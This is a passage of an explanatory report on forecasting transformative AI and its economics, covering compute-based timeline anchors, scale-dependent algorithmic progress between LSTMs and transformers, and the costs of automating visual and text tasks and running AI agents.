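The new requirement falls between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon medians, but this is at most weak evidence for her anchors. The comparison is rough because effective compute depends on the baseline year, and Crox derived the figure from what AI systems could already do, without reference to brains. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works at the AI Futures Project, recalls getting a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet after changing its parameters to ones he considered more accurate. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo's main change was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computing required.

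The same anchors can also give much later dates if other inputs change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted some of those inputs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, whereas Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar put their numbers into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although they came two years after Cotra's.

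Even an accurate forecast of the date would be weak evidence for the anchors. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than a year, and all six median dates fall within about 13 years of one another. An error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only three years, but it would turn a $1 billion training run into a $1 trillion one. The anchors are therefore much less useful for estimating costs than for estimating dates.

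No one has yet trained a transformative model by Cotra's definition, so how much computing one requires is still unknown. If Crox's growth rates are about right, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025 without a tenfold rise in economic growth, which counts somewhat against that anchor. The short-horizon anchor looks more plausible than it did in 2020. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, and the best of them can now do some work that takes a skilled person more than a day. Short-horizon training has thus worked much better than Cotra's case for long horizons suggested, and the computing used so far is still below the short-horizon median. Astral Codex Ten considers this anchor "ruled out", because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy, but that argument treats the length of a training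 example as the length of task that the finished model can do.

Alexander also argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so the model's estimates barely change if it uses only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The LessWrong rebuttal argues that readers should doubt the other estimates because the same method produces one based mostly on nematodes. That goes too far, since an error about worms doesn't affect the formula for neural networks. But the fact that errors cancel doesn't show that the middle estimate is correct, and that estimate still depends on an untested assumption that a transformative model must be about ten times the size of a brain.

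### What newer forecasts start from

Later forecasters have mostly replaced biology with measurements of AI itself. Epoch AI built a model similar to Cotra's but used scaling laws to set a limit on the computing needed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, initially used time horizons to forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knows what time horizon this would require. In mid-2026 the group added two other starting points, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the leading company's revenue, and gave the most weight to the speed-up.

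The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On these estimates, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The current speed-up is hard to measure. The research organization METR found speed-ups as low as 1.04 in one study, but thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Revenue is easier to observe, but it depends on prices and on how much computing a company devotes to customers. To project revenue, the group assumed it would keep rising tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index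 of capabilities, as it had so far.

These starting points avoid Yudkowsky's objection because they don't require a conversion between brains and chips, but they apply only to the kind of AI that produced the data. A speed-up measured in programmers who use language models is little help in estimating what it would cost to automate the same work by emulating a brain, or to automate physical work with robots.

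Forecasts based on time horizons still require a forecast of computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons have grown steadily because computing has, and that they will grow more slowly if investment growth slows. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing, it estimates that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than simply extending the trend would suggest.

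## How a change of neural network design altered training costs

Effective compute puts better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms on a single scale. Some economic models use that scale to calculate what share of human work machines can do at each date. This works only if the same exchange rate between physical and effective compute applies to every kind of AI. The switch between neural network designs that began in 2017 is a good test of whether such a rate exists.

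### Two models that run on effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs, and "readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The effective compute of the largest training run is

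software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

where "software" is the number of operations with 2020 methods that one operation with current methods is worth.

Davidson guessed that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. If effective compute grew about 3.2-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. In the full model, AI also raises spending and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. These effects cut the time to five years with Davidson's best guesses, and to a median of three years across simulations with varied inputs.

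The formula has no term for the kind of AI, so a new method affects the result only by raising the value of "software". Davidson says the framework assumes developers will improve and scale up existing machine learning without needing a new paradigm.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, has a similar structure. Let H be the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S the number of effective operations each one is worth. The cost of one effective operation per year is then

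1 / (H × S).

An H100 chip that costs $30,000 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 per dollar. Doubling either software efficiency (S) or hardware performance per dollar (H) halves the cost of effective compute, but only better software helps the chips already in use.

GATE then turns effective compute, C, into a share of tasks. The share stays at a starting value f₀ until C reaches a threshold C₀, and then rises with the logarithm of C until it reaches 100% at T:

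share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀).

Suppose machines already do 10% of tasks, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and full automation takes 10^30. At 10^28 FLOP the automated share is 55%, whether developers reached that level with more chips, better algorithms or a new kind of network.

The model separates fixed from running costs and allows a limited trade-off between them through test-time computation. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much computing per task has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. But tasks in the model differ only in complexity, so it leaves out the cost of a robot's body. Epoch's researchers concede that ignoring the difference between mental and manual work probably matters a good deal, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

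### Why one conversion factor may not exist

In both models, a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by a fixed proportion. This is right only if the two designs follow scaling laws with the same exponent, so that the better one needs, say, a fifth of the compute at every level of performance.

Suppose error is C^−0.04 for design A and C^−0.05 for design B, where C is training compute. Design B then needs only C^0.8 compute to match design A at compute C, so it reduces the compute required by a factor of C^0.2.

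| Compute used by A | Error | Compute B needs for the same error | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.40 | 10^8 | 100 times |
| 10^15 | 0.25 | 10^12 | 1,000 times |
| 10^20 | 0.16 | 10^16 | 10,000 times |
| 10^25 | 0.10 | 10^20 | 100,000 times |

No single number converts B's compute into A's, because the two designs also differ in how much more compute they need to improve. Halving the error takes about 34 million times as much compute with A, but only about a million times as much with B. Even if chips got cheaper at the same rate for both, the cost of reaching a given quality would fall along a different curve for each design.

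### Replacing LSTMs with transformers

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which processed text one word at a time and kept a running memory of earlier words. A transformer compares each word directly with the earlier ones. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and others that algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error.

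Most of the efficiency gains were small. The largest, 87%, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 67%, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 44%. A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output, gave 17%. Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

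Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a *Model T* engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Even with generous estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

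They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, on the same web text. Some error is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. After subtracting that part, they fitted these scaling laws:

transformer error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

By these formulas, halving the remaining error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an error of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at an error of 2.5. When the team removed four later innovations from the transformer, the exponent hardly changed, going from 0.093 to 0.089. Those innovations therefore acted much like the fixed percentage discount that economic models assume, while switching from the LSTM to the transformer saved a larger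 share of compute at lower errors.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing computing differently between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more computing use most of it for larger models, with a smaller increase in data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much more computing the 2020 split requires than the 2022 one. There is almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, but the 2020 split requires 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 46 times as much at 10^25. This saving required no new kind of network or chip. The estimate assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

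At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs accounts for a 352-fold gain, the rebalancing for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The switch and the rebalancing, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The original figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large as this total.

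The gap is very large in dollars. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost $130,000. Matching an early transformer trained that way, with the right balance of size and data, would take an LSTM about 1,300 times as much compute, or $170 million. The cost of the same quality of work therefore depended heavily on the design, even on the same chips. (Graphics chips also suit transformers better, which a FLOP count ignores.)

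### How far to trust the extrapolation

These dollar figures are based on much smaller experiments. Budgets in 2023 were roughly 100,000 times those in the experiments, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the figures. If the LSTM's error is held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total throughout that range, so their importance is better established than their exact size.

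The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage in the experiments, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more tuning might have given the LSTM a better exponent. They also left out newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM, so their result does not show that recurrent networks in general must scale worse.

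Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether design affects the exponent. Studies from 2017 and 2022 found little change across the designs they tested, and attributed the slope mainly to the data. A 2021 study of speech found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, though *GATE* cites the same study as evidence that LSTMs can do better on some tasks. If the curves cross, the design that looks cheaper in small experiments can be more expensive at full scale. The two fitted formulas above cross at about 10^13 FLOP, well below the range Gundlach's team fitted, so the exact figure is unreliable.

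### Progress compared with what?

Different exponents also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. If a developer uses design B from the invented example and quadruples its compute each year, B's advantage over design A grows by 41% a year, even if the developer never changes the algorithm. That growth looks like algorithmic progress when A is the baseline, but there is no progress when B is the baseline.

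Gundlach and colleagues found the same thing with their fitted curves. They considered a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts", a method that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grew by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stayed at a factor of two, a growth rate of 0%.

GATE treats software and physical compute as separate multipliers. Software efficiency rises with research spending, and the size of a training run doesn't affect how much an algorithm saves. This is a problem if much of the past gain came from using algorithms whose savings grow with scale. Measured algorithmic progress would then slow if training runs stopped growing, and a model with separate multipliers, fitted to the period of rapid growth, would miss that slowdown.

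Published rates of software improvement differ widely, partly because each study uses a different reference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability to compare models that had never taken the same test. They used data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. Epoch AI reports that developers needed about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

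*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute and estimates that the compute required falls 16- to 60-fold a year. One objection, in a reply on LessWrong, is that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which makes later models look better by comparison.

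| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gains over an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho's earlier paper | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a combined scale of capability | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Models that used the least compute for their level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

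The compute needed for a given result falls about 9-fold over three years at the lowest rate and about 216,000-fold at the highest. Some of the difference is probably real, because the rates cover different periods and MIRI's figure includes training after the initial stage of learning from text. But a forecaster who uses one of these rates for the growth of S in GATE is also choosing a reference model.

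### Gains that other designs might share

Some algorithmic progress is not tied to a single neural network design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly known transformer recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on a set of fairly easy tests, because measuring error on a fixed text would favour models trained on similar text. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold.

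The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, and their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores. If that held for other designs, cleaner text would also have made an LSTM cheaper to train, and that part of the fall in cost would be technology-neutral. But Patel and Han tested only transformers, and they expect data quality to matter less for large models, which can store both useful and useless text.

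They also warn against reading the 3.7-fold figure as the full value of research on models. Much of that research made large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or reducing the memory they needed. A measure of compute saved at small scale leaves this out. A design that breaks down at 10^24 FLOP can't match the quality of one that doesn't, whatever the compute budget, so the difference between them can't be expressed as a finite multiple of compute.

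### Anthropic's training runs

In an unusual disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported. He said that outsiders usually overestimated the figure, and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, notes that the total includes the later stages of training, and that the strongest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

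This is good evidence that physical compute alone is a poor guide to capability, but it doesn't settle whether effective compute is a better one. A conversion factor requires knowing how much compute an older algorithm would have needed to match the new models, which McCandlish's statement doesn't include. The statement also affects estimates like the sixfold one, which rely on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those figures were too high by a constant factor, the estimated rate would not change, but if the overestimates have grown over time, algorithms have improved faster than the estimate suggests.

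The statement is compatible with the experiments on LSTMs, which cover a different period and a narrower kind of progress. Gundlach's team studied innovations only up to 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of prediction error, the quantity in the scaling laws above, and noted that this error does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models could therefore have the same error after the first stage of training but very different abilities by the time customers use them.

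Prediction error has not fallen at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved about seven times as fast from early 2026 as they had from 2022 to 2025, on a fixed test drawn from the company's own code. The paper plots error against release date, so the plot can't show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who had assumed constant growth in effective compute would have missed the change.

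### When one index is good enough

A single conversion factor works well for comparing similar designs. Given the fitted exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, even a millionfold increase in compute would change the modern transformer's advantage over the early one by less than a factor of two, which is smaller than many other uncertainties in a forecast.

It also works over short periods, when compute has little time to grow. In the invented example, tripling design B's budget raises its advantage over A by about 32%, while a 100,000-fold increase multiplies it by about 18.

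Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defends short comparisons on similar grounds. Davidson considers whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development through better algorithms, with little growth in computing. Scale-dependent gains weaken the case for this, because past algorithms benefited from growing training runs.

Davidson illustrates the size of the bias with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company had used the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models.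 Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress over similar intervals, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

Even the 18-fold error might be tolerable in a broad forecast such as the 2023 takeoff model, because Davidson's range for the gap between 20% and full automation spans a factor of 10 million. The index is much less useful to a firm choosing between two designs, since which design is cheaper can depend on the size of the model the firm needs. It is least useful for comparing neural networks with approaches whose main expenses are not computing. For example, H × S leaves out the cost of a brain scan, which might be $4 billion or $100 billion.

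## Custom vision systems and general language models at work

Computing is a small part of the cost of many AI systems. A factory that commissions software to inspect its products by camera mostly pays for engineers and labelled images, and an office that uses a language model may spend more on checking the output than on producing it. Researchers at MIT FutureTech have examined both technologies, so we can compare them on whether a firm should use them to replace paid labour.

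### What a custom vision system costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated when US firms would save money by automating visual tasks, such as checking trays for missing items or looking for anomalies in medical images. They searched O*NET by hand and found 414 such tasks in businesses outside farming. (Saccocio and Thompson later gave the coverage as about 1,000 tasks in roughly 800 occupations, but the paper counts 414, from a database of 1,016 occupations.)

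The calculation starts with the accuracy each task requires. For each one, the researchers asked about nine people who knew the job how accurate a competent worker has to be. They assumed that a firm would buy a system with exactly that accuracy, since a less accurate one could not replace the worker and a more accurate one would cost far more.

They then estimated how many labelled images it would take to bring an existing vision model up to that accuracy. In their formula, the error rate is proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.12, so halving the error takes about 320 times as many images. If 10,000 images give 90% accuracy, 95% takes about 3.2 million and 97.5% takes about a billion. The formula comes from systems with accuracies of up to 95%, but about 40% of the tasks need more, so the cost estimates for those tasks are extrapolations.

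Engineering adds $1,765,000 for building and deploying the system and $242,840 a year for maintaining it. Both figures come from one case study of a demand-forecasting system, and the model applies them to every visual task. Over a five-year life, at a 5% discount rate, engineering alone costs about $2.87 million.

Running the system costs very little. The model includes one chip-hour, about 40 cents, for each hour of human work replaced. This is a deliberate overestimate, since the chip could classify about 50 million images in that time.

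The saving is the pay and benefits of everyone who does the task, multiplied by the share of their time the task takes. For example, if five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients, automating those checks would save their bakery $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over the system's life after discounting. A bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering cost.

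### Why most visual work was not worth automating

This calculation produced the earlier finding that only 23% of the pay for visual tasks went to work worth automating. It was based on 2022 wages, 2023 computing prices and the assumption that each firm built its own systems. Visual tasks accounted for only 1.6% of all pay, so those worth automating accounted for about 0.4%. These estimates apply to custom vision systems at that time and don't measure the share of work AI could profitably do today.

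The 23% estimate is fairly robust within the model. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one cost at a time, including cutting engineering costs by 80%, the share never rose above 33%. They also tested a "bare-bones" system with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Even then, the share was only 49%, and a bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even. A visual task usually takes up a small part of each worker's day, and most firms employ few people who do it.

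Cheaper chips would do little to lower the total cost, because computing is such a small part of it. The researchers expected computing to get 22% cheaper each year but had no comparable forecast for engineering or labelled data. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, points out that whichever cost falls most slowly will hold back adoption. Even if the cost of a whole system halved every year, half of the visual work would not become worth automating until 2026 in the researchers' model. So there is little reason to expect the cost of custom vision systems to fall as steeply as the price of language models.

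Sharing a system makes a much larger difference. If one system for each task served the entire US economy, the visual tasks worth automating would account for 88% of the pay for all visual tasks. The technology is the same as in the 23% estimate, but many more users share the fixed cost. Most of the gain appears once a system serves a whole industry group, such as all the firms in one narrow line of manufacturing.

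The 88% is an upper estimate. It assumes vendors charge no more than their costs, but Brookings warns that high fixed costs could leave some markets with a single supplier. It also assumes that a system built for one firm works at another. In one of the team's case studies, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and no outside vendor was likely to have enough pictures of them. The estimate also leaves out the cost of persuading thousands of firms to join a platform.

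### When it pays to automate part of a task

The model covers only systems that take over a task completely. In the model by Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, firms can choose how much of each task to automate.

To find out what accuracy costs, they took a model that had already learned 500 kinds of object and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on new kinds. They tried 80 combinations of the number of categories (2 to 500), the number of images per category (13 to 1,300) and the size of the model (about 7,000 to 88 million parameters). With 50 observations of each combination, they fitted this scaling law:

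prediction error = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G),

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data, and most of them depend on the number of categories. Each input reduces only its own term, so adding more images helps less and less unless the developer also trains a larger model for longer.

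The researchers used this law to compare a small system with a larger one that trained on four times as many images and used 100 times as much computing per round of training. On a task with two categories, the small system saved 80% of the human time and the larger one saved 91%. On a task with 500 categories, the larger system raised the saving from 35% to 75%. Extra accuracy is therefore expensive on simple tasks that a cheap system already does fairly well, and more worthwhile on complicated ones.

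To get from accuracy to time saved, they measured how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types. Each yes-or-no decision can halve the possibilities, so identifying a part takes three decisions. If the AI reliably narrows the choice to two types, the worker has one decision left, and the model counts two-thirds of the work as automated. In general, the share saved is

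r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

where H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the part, H_AI is what remains after the AI's answer, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker's. In the example these are 3, 1 and 0.

The formula is based on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when they faced more uncertainty. Those results may be a poor guide to a job like radiology, where a doctor might examine the whole scan again whatever the AI suggests. If so, using AI to narrow down the answer would save less time than the formula predicts.

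An invented example shows why firms often stop short of full automation. Engineering costs $200,000. Data and training cost another $20,000 for a system that does half of the work, $100,000 for 80%, $500,000 for 95% and $2.5 million for all of it. The table adds these costs to the pay of the people who do the rest of the work. Each column is for a different amount of work, measured by what people would be paid to do all of it over the system's life.

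| Share automated | $200,000 of work | $1 million of work | $10 million of work | $100 million of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $320,000 | $720,000 | $5.2 million | $50.2 million |
| 80% | $340,000 | $500,000 | $2.3 million | $20.3 million |
| 95% | $710,000 | $750,000 | $1.2 million | $5.7 million |
| 100% | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

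A firm that pays $200,000 for the work should keep its workers, one that pays $1 million should automate 80% of the work, and one that pays $10 million should automate 95%. Going from 95% to 100% costs an extra $2 million and saves the last 5% of the pay, so it is worthwhile only if the firm pays more than $40 million for the work.

The estimates for the US economy have the same pattern. When each firm builds its own systems, automation replaces 10.8% of the pay for visual work. Partly automated tasks account for 8.4 percentage points of this and fully automated tasks for 2.4. When one system serves the whole economy, automation replaces 99.6% of the pay, with 95.8 points from fully automated tasks.

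Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this for firms that build systems alone, but not for shared systems. Even sharing within an industry group raises the total to 96.7%, and people do only about 7% of the visual work, on average, in tasks that are partly automated at that scale.

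The firm-level estimates are also less certain than they look. The 2024 paper estimated 23% for full automation by individual firms, and the 2026 paper estimated 2.4%, although both started from the same list of visual tasks. The 2026 paper assumes that a task with several visual parts needs a separate system for each part, that developers run 1,000 rounds of training to get a system right, and that firms retrain it six times a year instead of once. It also lists the chip's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, whereas its source gives 4 trillion a second. If that mistake entered the calculation, the paper greatly overestimates the cost of training, and 2.4% is probably too low.

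### Buying a general model by the token

A general language model spreads its development cost over more users than a shared vision system, because one model serves many tasks as well as many firms. In the table, the firm with $200,000 of work could not afford any custom system. If a general model could do 80% of that work for $5,000 in set-up costs and fees, the firm would pay $45,000 in total, including $40,000 for the remaining work but not the cost of checking the model's output.

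Checking matters because firms pay for accuracy at different times with the two technologies. The custom systems in the 2024 paper are by assumption as accurate as the workers they replace, so they have no review cost, and the firm has paid for that accuracy in advance through data and engineering. A general model is cheap to start using, but the firm may have to pay someone to find and correct its errors for as long as it uses the model.

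Whether this saves money depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the task. A manager can usually read a letter faster than write one. A bakery could use a general model to check photos of its ingredients for spoilage, but if a baker still had to inspect each ingredient to confirm the result, the bakery would save nothing, however cheap the model was.

Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to need less customisation than vision models, because language skills transfer better between settings and firms already hold a lot of text. But they thought many firms would still have to fine-tune a model on specialised knowledge, and they left open how many language tasks would not need fine-tuning.

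### How often the output is usable

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve text. They collected up to two realistic examples of each task, and five of the models attempted each example. People with experience of the work graded the answers from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 grades. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's.

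Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimal standard rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Saccocio and Thompson took their figure of about two-thirds, mentioned earlier, from this study.

Suppose a 90-minute task costs $45 in wages, using the model costs 50 cents, and a 15-minute review costs $7.50. If a person redoes every failed task from scratch, as in the GDPval calculation, the average cost is $26 at a 60% success rate and $21.50 at 70%. That increase in the success rate saves $4.50 a task, while making the model free would save only 50 cents.

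An average success rate also doesn't show where the failures are. As Saccocio and Thompson point out, a model that succeeds two-thirds of the time could do some tasks perfectly and others badly, or be unreliable at all of them. In the first case, a firm could learn which tasks to hand over and stop checking them. In the second, it would have to keep checking everything.

The length of a task doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered success by only about 7 percentage points from the 60% average. On METR's software and research tasks, the same increase would lower success from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually and across most text tasks at once. For a firm, short tasks aren't much safer to leave unchecked than long ones. If it required an 80% success rate, even the best models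 in the study could handle only tasks that take a person up to about five minutes.

The survey probably overstates how cheaply firms could use these models. Its prompts contained all the information needed for the task, and the researchers did not count the cost of connecting a model to a firm's systems. They included only tasks for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They also limited answers to 700 words. Graders judged the examples realistic, but work that takes days rarely produces such a short answer, so the longest tasks may have been simpler in the survey than they are at work.

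The newest models in the study, however, are now more than a year old. If success rates have kept rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, the best models would now succeed on about 80% of the 90-minute tasks. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks by 2030, but they call this a fast scenario because growth in computing may slow. At a 90% success rate, the example task would cost $12.50, with review making up 60% of that.

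### The information a model needs

A general model has a lower fixed cost than a custom system, but the cost isn't zero. Appel and colleagues studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and businesses that had connected it to their own software. Tasks with longer answers tended to be more complex, and they came with more background information. Across tasks, each 1% increase in input length was associated with only a 0.38% increase in output length.

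Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task requires. If complex work does need this much background, a firm must first collect it. A programmer's files may already be in one place, while a sales strategy could depend on what several account managers remember. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise before they can use AI for such work. Like the cost of a custom vision system, this is a fixed cost that a small firm may be unable to recover.

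### Why businesses used Claude more for costlier tasks

The earlier finding that businesses used Claude most for costlier tasks comes from the same data. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up a far larger share of use. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1% higher average cost was associated with a 3% higher share of use.

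This doesn't mean that high prices attract customers, since costlier tasks tend to be longer and may replace more expensive labour. Spending $1 to save $60 of a programmer's time is a better bargain than spending 10 cents to save $1 of a clerk's, although it costs ten times as much.

Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupational group, adjusting for how people worked with Claude on them. They found that people used Claude 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more. If the relationship is causal, cutting a task's price by 10% would increase Claude's use for it by about 3%.

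A 3% increase in use after a 10% cut in token prices may be a stronger response than it looks, because tokens are only part of what a firm pays. If they make up a fifth of the full cost, as in McKinsey's example of a bank, the cut lowers the full cost by only 2%, and a 3% increase in use is a fairly strong response. The estimate can't show whether firms respond weakly to the full cost or tokens are just a small part of it, because it includes neither the cost of review nor the wages saved.

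It also compares tasks at one time, with one supplier, so it doesn't show what the same businesses would do if Claude became cheaper or a competitor cut its prices. It leaves out firms that found Claude too expensive to use. The custom vision estimates suggest that this group could be large, since a record of the systems that firms had bought would have left out most visual work.

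## The hourly cost of language-model agents

An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, can use millions of tokens, while a model that answers one question uses few. The agent's running cost, c, may therefore be large even before anyone reviews the output. Most agents run similar neural networks on similar chips, so if cost depended only on the broad kind of technology, they should all cost about the same per hour of human work replaced.

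### Hourly rates from METR's chart

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asked how those hourly rates were changing. METR had found that the length of software tasks agents could complete had been growing exponentially for seven years. Ord noted that over the same period, models had become about 4,000 times larger and had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the length of the tasks and the cost of completing them both tripled every year, agents would stay equally expensive relative to people. If costs grew faster, agents would become able to do long tasks well before they were worth paying for.

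Ord estimated the hourly cost from a chart in METR's report on GPT-5, which plots the 50% time horizon a model reaches against the spending allowed per task. He did not use METR's total spending because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that point. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost. If a model needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10. The hours measure how long a person would need for the task. Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons, points out that agents that solve a task usually finish much faster than a person would.

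Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that touched the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they touch, which he called the "sweet spot". Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before this point and by less than 1% after it. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admitted that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to the conditions under which METR measures its headline horizons.

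| Worker | Point on the chart | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
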